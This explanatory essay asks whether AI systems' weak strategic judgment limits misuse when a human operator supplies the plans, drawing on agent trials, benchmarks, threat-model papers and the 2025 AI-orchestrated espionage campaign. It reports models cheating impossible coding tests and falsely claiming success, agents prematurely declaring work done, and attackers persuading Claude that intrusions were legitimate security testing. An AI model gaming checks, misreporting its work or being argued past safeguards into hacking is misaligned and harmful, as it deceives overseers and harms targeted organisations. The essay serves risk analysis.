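# Weak AI judgment and misuse: when people supply the strategy and AI the technical work

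## What does AI judgment lack, and how large is the gap in late 2026?

AI systems in late 2026 are far better at technical work whose results someone can check than at deciding what work is worth doing. They write and repair large programs, but they choose poorly among projects, priorities and plans. An attack needs a plan as well as tools, but a malicious person can supply the plan and leave the technical work to the AI. Weak AI judgment may therefore delay dangerous uses of AI less than some people hope. The length of the delay depends partly on what AI judgment lacks and how large the gap is.

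An ordinary software project includes both work that can be tested and work that can't. Suppose a chain of dental clinics wants to replace its appointment program. Much of the job can be tested. Programmers can check whether the new program runs, whether it gives the same answers as the old one on fifty thousand stored appointments, and which of the two is faster. There is no such test for whether to replace the program or patch the old one for another few years, which of the receptionists' complaints deserves a month of work, or how to arrange the code so that a stranger can change it later. These decisions can be good or bad, but nobody can try out the alternatives overnight and compare the results.

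A *checkable task* is one whose result someone can test easily and reliably, such as whether a program runs. *Open-ended judgment* means making good choices where no quick test shows which choice was right, as in strategy, setting priorities, choosing targets, and taste. The *judgment gap* is how far an AI's open-ended judgment trails its own skill at checkable tasks. The gap can widen even while the AI's judgment improves, if its technical skill improves faster.

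The word "reliably" matters in the definition because a model can pass a bad test without doing the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites findings that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

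*Misuse* is a person intentionally using AI to cause harm. *Misalignment* is an AI pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers and users did not want. An *operator* is the person or group directing an AI system in an operation, and a *decision point* is a moment in that operation when someone must choose a target, approve a step, or stop. *Uplift* is how much AI improves what a person can achieve.

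### Why checkable tasks advance faster

Developers improve their models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works poorly without a trustworthy score. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Replaying the clinics' stored appointments meets nearly all of these conditions, while deciding which complaint deserves a month of work meets none of them very well.

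The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that when a task doesn't meet the listed criteria, AI has to gain skill at it indirectly, by imitating people or by carrying over what it learned from training on something else. He includes creative and strategic work among the tasks where AI lags.

Checking also helps after training, while the AI is working. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt admits to having underrated this. An AI with a checkable task can write its own tests, try something, see what fails, fix it, and carry on for as long as somebody pays for the computing. It will sometimes get confused and make bad calls, but the tests expose most of them, so few mistakes are fatal. On work without such checks, the same model makes the same sort of bad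 calls, struggles to recognise them, and builds on them.

If an AI can notice and repair each of its mistakes, the length of a project no longer matters much, and each doubling of the length it can manage is easier than the last. Greenblatt thinks AI has already reached that stage on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Self-checking also seems to matter more than the training advantage. Greenblatt estimates that performance drops most when the AI can no longer easily check its own work, even if developers can still score the task during training.

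### Greenblatt's estimate and what went wrong in practice

The usual measure here is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made the measure well known. As of March 2026, Greenblatt estimated that public models had a time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. By this estimate, their horizon on these tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's own set. Greenblatt had earlier expected a factor of about 4, and now thought one well above 100 was plausible.

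These are one researcher's estimates, based partly on trials whose details Greenblatt did not publish. They are time horizons at 50% reliability, and Greenblatt thought the horizon at 90% was much shorter. The factor of 20 also doesn't measure the judgment gap alone. METR's original tasks mostly have checkable answers too, so a good part of the difference reflects how well a task can be done by trial and error.

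Greenblatt had AI agents work on small pieces of empirical safety research and found that the biggest obstacle was poor taste and judgment, meaning weakness at "making reasonable/good calls in cases that aren't totally straightforward". The agents made somewhat bad choices, or thought a result was good when it wasn't. They could still finish chunks of fairly simple projects that would take an unaided person a day to a few weeks. Greenblatt often had the AI do everything much more thoroughly, so that a large amount of low-value work made up for its poor sense of which work was valuable.

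The agents did better on two very large software projects, completing what looked like three to twelve months of useful work after Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and how to measure it. But they set priorities badly, left the code in poor shape, and tended to declare the work finished before trying any serious improvement. On a harder task, improving something that experts had already optimised, they made perhaps as much progress as a strong professional would in a week. They had trouble finding good ideas, deciding which ones to investigate, and dividing their effort, and they spent most of their time on small tweaks.

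The agents lose sight of the larger purpose, put effort into the wrong things, and are poor at judging whether a result is good or whether they are done. Greenblatt noticed that many of their errors were obvious to a person who barely knew the project. He expected that a human spending fifteen minutes a day giving tips would help a lot, though the agents weren't especially good at taking advice.

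Greenblatt tentatively suggests that taste lags because it comes mostly from pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and doesn't carry over well from one field to another. On this account, pretraining advances two or three times more slowly than AI progress as a whole. If that is right, a burst of progress in pretraining could shrink the gap quickly, and Greenblatt thought 2026 might bring one.

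### Kinds of hard-to-verify task

"Hard to verify" covers several different situations, and they are unlikely to yield at the same speed.

Some checks are possible but expensive. An engineer who changes how a company trains its largest models can learn whether the change helped only by running a big, expensive experiment. AI will probably master such tasks sooner than tasks where no amount of money would provide an answer, although Greenblatt points out that using expensive experiments sparingly itself takes taste. Other checks are slow. If it takes six years to find out whether a company entered the right market, an AI can't learn much from the result.

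People judge some tasks well even without a written rule for success. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of recognising a bus in a picture. Hardly anyone could specify what makes the answer correct, but human labels are reliable enough to train on. They contrast this with work where human judgment is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence, and physicists gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Training an AI on expert approval in such a field would teach it the experts' errors. It would also tend to leave in place the mistakes that reviewers are worst at spotting, since training removes the ones they catch.

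Physicists recovered from their mistaken belief in the aether because they could try again, but some decisions allow no second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deploying a powerful AI because of a mistaken safety assessment, and the same is true of any choice that an opponent will punish immediately. Repetition makes AI very strong at software, but it doesn't help with these decisions.

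### TASTE, a test of research judgment

The most careful published attempt to measure one kind of AI judgment is Anthropic's *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), which tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Experts scored an estimated 77%, and random guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort.

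Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out the questions that might have prompted these proposals, then write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 such questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence in each score. Four researchers read the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they argued over their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 comparisons over 50 proposals.

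This filtering was necessary because the experts hardly agreed with one another. Before discussion, one researcher's preferences matched another's 53% of the time. Restricting the data to confident judgments made after discussion raised that to 68%, and requiring a wide gap in scores raised it further. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions to find out why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can resolve disagreements of this kind, but 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about how the research would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes research worth doing.

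In the headline comparison of 60% with 77%, the higher figure is the practical ceiling. It is the rate at which other researchers' scores matched the confident ones, so a model that judged exactly as well as a typical expert would score about 77%. The 92 comparisons are also the easy ones, where someone saw a wide difference between two proposals and felt sure of it. On an ordinary pair, the experts themselves were close to guessing, so there is no shared standard for measuring how far a model falls short. Agreement with the experts also doesn't show that a judgment is correct, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research, and all ten judges came from two organisations in the same small field.

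The sample is also small. Over 92 comparisons, random guessing would score between roughly 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the models' scores covered almost exactly that range, from about 41% to 60%. Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models, and the best of nineteen random guessers would also score near 60%. They describe Fable 5 as narrowly above chance, and the data could hardly support a stronger claim. But Fable 5's score rose with effort in two versions of the test, which looks more like skill than luck. It went from 48% to 60% when the model compared proposals side by side, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time.

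Part of the failure also came from fairly shallow biases. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question printed above it, although the instructions for both models and researchers warned against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, scores on the 18 affected comparisons rose by 17 points. TASTE therefore supports the claim that models in mid-2026 were worse than experts at this task, but it gives only a rough idea of how much worse.

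### Is the gap closing?

TASTE's models predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The main evidence on newer systems is METR's report of November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

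METR also tried tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the designs were useful for their research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of them useful. Yet METR also rates the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while a year ago it rated models "clearly below the bar". These findings are somewhat in tension. Probably the best designs are now respectable but still not something a researcher would use as is. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

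Going from clearly below to borderline above in a year is fast enough that anyone counting on weak judgment to last should take it seriously, but there is very little data. METR has few judgment tasks, as Faisal notes, and most of the human completion times in its new set are estimates. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Time horizons on checkable tasks are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

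Evidence from inside AI companies points to a large remaining gap in judgment. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says its people still choose what to work on, which findings to follow up, and whether to expand, delay or release a system. OpenAI published a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. The agents likely struggled with these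 coding tasks, even though coding is supposed to be easy to check, because code inside a large company has to fit systems and plans that no test suite fully captures.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data of this sort to argue that METR's measure overstates the models' abilities. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google's. In the spring, Greenblatt had put the difference between METR's tasks and internal company tasks at a factor of two or three, though at 50% reliability and without Naam's extrapolation, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Neither estimate isolates judgment, because an agent can also fail at real work when it lacks background that every employee has or when the tools are unfamiliar.

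AI judgment is improving relative to people's, and on evaluation design it has improved a good deal in a year, but it is probably falling further behind the models' own technical skill. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that the benchmarks showing faster AI progress since 2024 lean towards programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to verify.

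Most kinds of judgment remain unmeasured. TASTE tests whether a model can recognise the better of two proposals, which is easier than thinking of a good one. METR's tasks cover evaluation design and the scoring of arguments. None of these tasks involves an opponent who reacts, a choice of target, a decision about when to stop, or keeping priorities steady for months while circumstances change. All of them come from research, mostly on AI. If taste carries over poorly from one field to another, as Greenblatt believes, a model's score on safety proposals is little guide to whether it would be better or worse at planning a fraud or a military campaign.

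### Are misuse and misalignment really separate?

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Ngo argued that as AIs become agents, misusing one will basically mean telling it to do something on its own. From then on, the operation looks much like one that the AI started for its own reasons.

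The defences overlap too. A company needs much the same tools to monitor its AIs for bad behaviour as to monitor its users. Looking for an AI that would suddenly switch to hidden aims resembles looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted. Ngo thought that the identity of the actors matters more for governments. The risk of terrorists getting biological weapons may be an argument against releasing AI models openly. If the concern is a state's military, which will have the AI regardless, open release might even help the defenders. Ngo's replacement category is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, in which it often makes no difference who is in charge.

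*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a case that fits both labels. Bob buys an AI system that plans business strategy, and it makes his company thrive. He suspects when he buys it that such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. The AI eventually takes over the future in pursuit of its strange aims, which it could do only because people like Bob knowingly accepted that outcome. Grace argues that outcomes result from several parties' choices at once, so there may be no single answer to whose values caused the disaster. A definition of misuse that requires intended harm would exclude Bob's choice, since he merely accepts the harm, but it would shift the difficulty without resolving it.

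Ngo's case is persuasive when the task is to monitor AI systems or sort out causes. Whether poor AI judgment prevents harm is a narrower question, and the answer depends on the part that Ngo sets aside. The person who gives the opening instruction picks the aim and often the target, which are the kind of choices AI makes badly. An operator who stays involved can keep making such choices as the work proceeds. A misaligned AI acting alone has to rely on its own judgment for all of them.

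The two labels are useful because they roughly indicate whether a person is available to make decisions. They fit less well when an operator gives one order and walks away, since the AI then has almost as little help as if it had started by itself. The same is true when an AI leads a coalition, since it would still have people to ask.

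## Why would a human operator remove the bottleneck?

Poor judgment holds an AI back only in the decisions it has to make itself. A former employee with a grudge may know which of a company's systems it could least afford to lose, and when a failure would hurt most, without being able to write a line of code. An AI that can write the code but has no idea what matters to the company suits such a person well. The argument that weak AI judgment gives little protection against misuse generalises from cases like this:

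1. A harmful operation needs both technical work and open-ended judgment.
2. An operator and an AI can divide the operation, so that the AI does the technical work and the operator makes the judgment calls.
3. The operator's judgment is good enough for the operation.
4. Therefore the AI's technical skill limits the operation, and the AI's judgment doesn't.

Hardly anyone would dispute premise 1. Premises 2 and 3 are empirical and may hold for some operations but not others. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and an AI did most of the technical work, and this division of labor seems to have been workable.

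The operator's own judgment is still a limit, since someone who picks a worthless target gains nothing useful however good the code is. The argument also holds only if the AI does what the operator asks, which developers' safeguards are supposed to prevent.

### Planning and awareness from outside the AI

Much of the writing on AI catastrophe concerns systems that need no such help. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the danger from AI systems with three properties:

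- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or political and military strategy.
- *Agentic planning* means making plans and carrying them out, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness* means that this model is broad and accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

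A system can have some of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because it models nothing beyond the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense if it has no objective that the plan serves.

Carlsmith's argument requires all three properties because it is about AIs that seek power for their own ends. Such an AI has to notice that power would be useful and work out how to get it. In misuse, either the person or the AI can supply the planning and awareness. People already have both, and some already want power.

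In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip story, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips converts human beings, along with everything else, because they contain usable material. An AI that was superb at optimising production but had no grasp of the wider world would, by itself, just go on making paperclips until somebody switched it off. But an owner who wanted power and had a good idea of how to get it could break a plan into steps the AI can carry out, guide it when a step requires an understanding of the situation, hide it from anyone who might interfere, and expand its use as the plan succeeds. Even though the AI wanted nothing itself, everyone except the owner would end up as helpless as in Bostrom's version.

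The modified story shows that a catastrophe is logically possible without an AI that has aims and strategic sense, but not that it would be easy to bring about. The story depends on the assumptions that skill at running a factory carries over to taking control of a society and that the owner recognises each critical moment in time to act.

The owner also has to supply some of what Carlsmith calls advanced capability, in addition to the planning and awareness. Carlsmith counts strategy as an example of advanced capability, and requires that a system be able to automate the relevant tasks more or less fully. An AI with a large judgment gap might meet that standard in engineering or hacking but fall well short of it in politics or war. A person who wanted to use it to take over a country would therefore have to be good at politics.

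Carlsmith's report does allow for dividing the work. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several simpler systems. One predicts a plan's effect on earnings, another generates plans, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and another splits the plan into smaller tasks. None of them is an agentic planner, but together they behave like one. Carlsmith notes that people could do some of these jobs, and thinks this might be a useful check on the AI. A malicious operator could use one of the same jobs to direct the AI towards harm. Carlsmith also expects pressure towards full automation as AI gets faster and people slow it down. If so, a human operator adds the most while AI judgment is still so poor that a person's input is worth the delay.

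One objection is that this only moves the agency to the person. If the person supplies the planning and awareness, then the pair has all three properties, and the danger is the one Carlsmith described. That description is fair, although Carlsmith would count the pair as human, as the report does with nations and corporations. But the ways to stop the pair are different. Police can arrest a person and a company can close an account, whereas preventing an AI from developing bad aims is an unsolved technical problem. A person and an AI also have to exchange instructions, which somebody might notice. And one person can direct only so many AIs at once, though this also weakens the argument that an operator removes the bottleneck, because the operator may run out of attention.

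Another objection is that this is ordinary dual-use risk, in which useful technology also helps people do harm. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, had no aims of its own, and people supplied the intelligence and the planning. The usual reply is that AI differs from earlier dual-use technology in its breadth, in how easily people can copy it, and in how fast it improves. These differences make AI a harder dual-use problem, but hardly a new kind of problem. The argument doesn't depend on the problem being new, because a technology can be dangerous without any judgment of its own, as a bomb is. But supplying that judgment can be difficult, and Stuxnet took a government years of preparation.

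### A model with made-up numbers

A little arithmetic shows how much an operator might add. Suppose an operation has *n* technical steps and *m* judgment calls, and fails if any of them goes wrong. Let *q* be the chance of getting each technical step right and *j* the chance of getting each judgment call right. If the steps are independent of one another, the whole operation succeeds with probability

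qⁿ × jᵐ

Suppose an operation requires 40 technical steps and 5 judgment calls. The AI gets 99% of the technical steps right but only half of the judgment calls. The human operator gets 90% of both right. These numbers are invented.

| Who does the work | Each technical step | Each judgment call | Whole operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.99 | 0.5 | about 2% |
| Operator alone | 0.9 | 0.9 | just under 1% |
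| AI on technical work, operator on judgment | 0.99 | 0.9 | about 40% |

Working alone, the AI and the operator would each nearly always fail. The AI completes all 40 technical steps 67% of the time but gets all five judgment calls right only 3% of the time. The operator gets all five judgment calls right 59% of the time but completes all 40 technical steps only 1.5% of the time.

The operator makes the AI about 19 times as likely to succeed, or (0.9/0.5)⁵, and the AI makes the operator about 45 times as likely to succeed, or (0.99/0.9)⁴⁰. The second figure is the uplift, and it would be the same for an AI with much better judgment, as long as the operator still made all five calls. If the model is roughly right, we can infer almost nothing about how much AIs help a competent person from evidence that they have poor strategic sense.

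In the model, technical progress also raises the chance of success far more when the AI has a human operator. If the AI's technical work became perfect, its chance of success would rise from about 2% to about 3% acting alone, and from 40% to 59% with an operator. Someone who watched only autonomous AIs would see the small gain and conclude that better coding skills hardly matter.

When a human supplies the judgment and an AI does the technical work, judgment is still the slightly larger obstacle, because five judgment calls with a 90% chance of success each are more likely to include a failure than forty technical steps with a 99% chance each. The operator has replaced the AI's judgment with human judgment, which limits the operation less but still limits it.

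### Cheaper technical work raises the value of judgment

The economists Gans and Goldfarb have studied this pattern in lawful work. *O-Ring Automation* models production in which the qualities of many tasks multiply, as in the formula above. When machines take over some tasks, the worker spends the same total time on fewer tasks. An operator who no longer has to write code could likewise spend longer on each decision. If that raised the accuracy of those decisions from 90% to 95%, the operation in the example would succeed about 52% of the time instead of 40%.

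Because the factors multiply, good judgment adds more when the technical work is good. Suppose somebody who gets 90% of the judgment calls right replaces somebody who gets half of them right. The change adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success if the technical steps succeed 90% of the time, but 37 points if they succeed 99% of the time.

Some of this literature uses "judgment" in a narrower sense. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, treats AI as a technology for prediction and uses "judgment" to mean deciding how good or bad each possible result would be. A weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but somebody still has to decide how much they would mind getting wet. In their model, prediction and judgment are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable, as long as judgment isn't too difficult. Malicious operators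 can supply this kind of judgment because they know what they want, though that is only part of strategy, and probably the easier part.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) is more relevant to misuse. It distinguishes three abilities: carrying out an improvement (*implementation skill*), noticing that there is an improvement to make (*opportunity judgment*), and knowing how to turn the result into something of value (*payoff judgment*). In the simplest version of the model, a worker finds an opportunity with probability γ, gains a net benefit M from acting on it, and then looks for another, stopping the first time they fail to find one. The expected total value is γM/(1−γ).

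That comes to M for a worker who finds an opportunity half the time, and 9M for one who finds an opportunity 90% of the time. A tool that makes each improvement easier to make raises M, so it is worth nine times as much to the second worker. Workers with less implementation skill gain more from the tool, because it replaces that skill. In one version of the model, a worker with half the skill gets twice the boost. Better payoff judgment usually makes the tool more valuable, but not if people rely on the tool so heavily, and cut their own effort so much, that the work succeeds less often than before.

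The people who gain most from AI are good at seeing what to do and bad at doing it. Agrawal and colleagues were thinking of designers and doctors, but the description also fits a former employee with a grudge.

Direct evidence for the theory is thin. Agrawal and colleagues cite only one study that comes close to separating these abilities, a randomised experiment by Roldán-Monés at a university debating competition. An AI tool helped weaker debaters argue more clearly, while it helped stronger ones with qualities such as refutation and credibility. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that clarity reflects implementation and the other qualities reflect judgment. That is plausible, but a debate score is a rough measure of either. None of these models includes a tool that refuses to help or an opponent who tries to make the work fail.

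In *AI as Strategist*, Gans (2025) asks what would happen if an AI took over strategy itself. He uses a definition from the economist Eric van den Steen, who describes strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". If so, a few good decisions by an operator could direct a very large amount of technical work. In the model's terms, *m* could stay small while *n* grew. The paper is not evidence that the judgment gap exists, because Gans assumes at the outset that AI is strong where data are plentiful and less credible where decisions rest on judgment, a picture he calls a caricature.

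### What independent steps leave out

The formula assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a similar model fitted METR's early results on AI time horizons quite well. In that model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long a person would take, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The model predicted that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the actual figures were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, or about a quarter.

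Ord later changed position, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, so the constant-rate model is too pessimistic about long tasks. But Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that time-horizon curves of the usual shape can't establish that failure becomes less likely within a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others. Agents tend to fail at the hard tasks early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate falls with length even though the rate within each task stays constant.

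Zhao also ran four experiments on two open models, asking for either a shorter or a longer sequence of steps. Both versions began with the same steps, and the models were less accurate on these in the longer version in all four experiments. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of material in the prompt. A step an AI gets right 99% of the time in a short job may therefore go wrong more often in a long one, which would make the formula too optimistic.

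Mistakes also affect what comes after them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, calls one form of this "self-conditioning", where a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. The paper estimates that roughly 20% of failures on a test of general assistant questions looked like this, as did 33% on simulated online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks.

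Recovering from errors has the opposite effect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These numbers are illustrative too, but they suggest that an operator who only occasionally reads the output and catches mistakes could matter as much as one who makes the big decisions.

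Agents seem to need human help. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by older multi-agent systems. The mistake that led to the failure typically came about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of runs, evidence against the mistaken belief turned up before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, tested what kind of help lets AI agents recover from their mistakes. They collected 619 failed runs of long office-style computer tasks, restored each run to various points after the decisive mistake, and let the same agent continue. Without hints, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered in 22% and 24% of cases, and no model recovered from a planning error. Telling an agent that something had gone wrong rescued only about a third of the cases that hints could rescue. Telling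 it which step had gone wrong, in which application and how nearly tripled the improvement in recovery, but the strongest models still failed to repair the damage more than half the time.

An operator who says "this looks wrong, try again" is therefore much less useful than one who can find the mistake. That raises the standard in premise 3. A layperson can easily spot some of these mistakes, as Greenblatt found with agents doing safety research, but spotting others requires understanding the technical work.

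Finally, the formula gives the chance of success in one attempt. An AI acting alone that succeeds 2% of the time would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 33 independent tries. Real tries wouldn't be independent, because an AI that misjudges a situation once is likely to misjudge it again. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, repeated runs at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Many victims would also be on guard well before the 33rd attempt. Still, poor judgment protects people less when an attacker can fail without consequence and try again.

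### When the argument fails

In the model, the operator's contribution depends on the operator making all the judgment calls and making them better than the AI would. Either assumption can turn out to be false.

Judgment may be inseparable from the technical work. The model has five judgment calls that the operator can recognize, but real projects are also full of choices that look like technical details. A programmer decides what to test, which odd result to ignore, and when the work is finished, and AI agents make these decisions badly. If the operation contains three more such choices that the operator never sees, and the AI gets each right half the time, the chance of success falls from 40% to about 5%. To prevent that, the operator would have to check the technical work, which requires the expertise the AI was supposed to provide.

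In Gans's model, each decision must also fit the others, as well as being right in itself. For example, selling to a luxury market fits with producing in small batches. An operator who sets the aim while the AI quietly settles the details may end up with parts that don't fit together, even if most of them are sensible on their own.

Even where the work can be divided between a person and AI, dividing it takes effort. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a series of steps and find that it can be cheapest to leave a step to AI even when a person would do it better, if AI is already doing the steps on either side. They also find that in practice AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. A busy operator might leave AI a decision it makes badly, along with the technical work it does well, just to avoid stopping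 to make the decision.

There may also be too many decisions for one person. If the operation needs ten judgment calls and the operator has time for only five, leaving the rest to the AI, the chance of success drops to about 1%, compared with 23% if the operator made all ten at the same 90% accuracy. Van den Steen's definition gives some reason to expect few important decisions, at least while the plan keeps working, but an opponent who keeps changing the situation can quickly force new ones.

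Finally, the operator may judge no better than the AI. Replacing the AI's judgment with the operator's multiplies the chance of success by the ratio of the operator's accuracy to the AI's, raised to the power *m*. With five calls, an operator who is right 60% of the time, against the AI's 50%, more than doubles the chance of success, from 2% to 5%. To reach 20%, the operator would have to be right 79% of the time. An operator who is right only 40% of the time and overrules the AI lowers the chance from 2% to below 1%.

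An operator can fail to improve on the AI's judgment because the operator's judgment is poor or because the AI's has become good, and these have opposite consequences for safety. If both have poor judgment, the operation probably fails, and the AI's weak judgment has protected people. If the AI's judgment has caught up with a capable person's, the operator still adds nothing, but the AI now succeeds 40% of the time on its own. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect human strategists with AI tools to remain competitive with AIs acting alone, which would delay the second case and keep capable operators useful in the meantime.

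## Who made the decisions in the first AI-run cyberattacks?

The best-documented case of an operator and an AI dividing a cyberattack between them is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

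Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. Anthropic doesn't define "tactical", but seems to mean the work of carrying out an attack rather than deciding whom to attack and how far to go.

### Six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, which people and the AI shared roughly as follows.

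| Phase | What people did | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Chose the organisations and persuaded the AI that the work was legitimate security testing | Almost nothing |
| Surveying them | Gave the order to start | Surveyed several organisations at once and picked out systems that looked valuable |
| Breaking in | Read the AI's findings and approved the move to active intrusion | Found weaknesses, prepared a way in, wrote up its findings and, once approved, went in |
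| Going further inside | Reviewed stolen credentials and approved their use | Worked out what each credential gave access to |
| Taking data | Settled what to take and keep | Searched the data, sorted it by intelligence value and summarised it |
| Keeping records | Apparently handed access over to other teams | Wrote the records |

On a shorter web page with the same title, Anthropic estimates that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical decision points per hacking campaign. Anthropic also says that operators began a campaign by entering a target, so this probably means four to six decisions for each organisation attacked.

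Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, testified under oath about the campaign in December 2025. He gave a preliminary estimate that Claude did "the work of a 10-person team managed by one human operator" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

Anthropic gives timings for two parts of the work. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness at a target, preparing a way in and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the intrusion. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database, copying its contents and sorting them, while a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. If the shorter human times went with the shorter Claude times, and the longer with the longer, people did about 3% to 5% of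 the work in these examples, measured by time. That is well below Anthropic's estimate of 10% to 20% for the whole campaign, presumably because the examples leave out choosing the targets, building the system that ran the AI, and a good deal of checking.

It's hard to know how much judgment went into a five-minute approval. Somebody who spends five minutes reviewing several hours of work can't redo it, and mostly has to trust the AI's summary. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the *Wall Street Journal* that people were involved only at "a few critical chokepoints". According to Technology Magazine (2026), Klein's examples of what these people told the AI included "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" Vague warnings like the second fixed few of the failed office tasks that Hu and colleagues studied.

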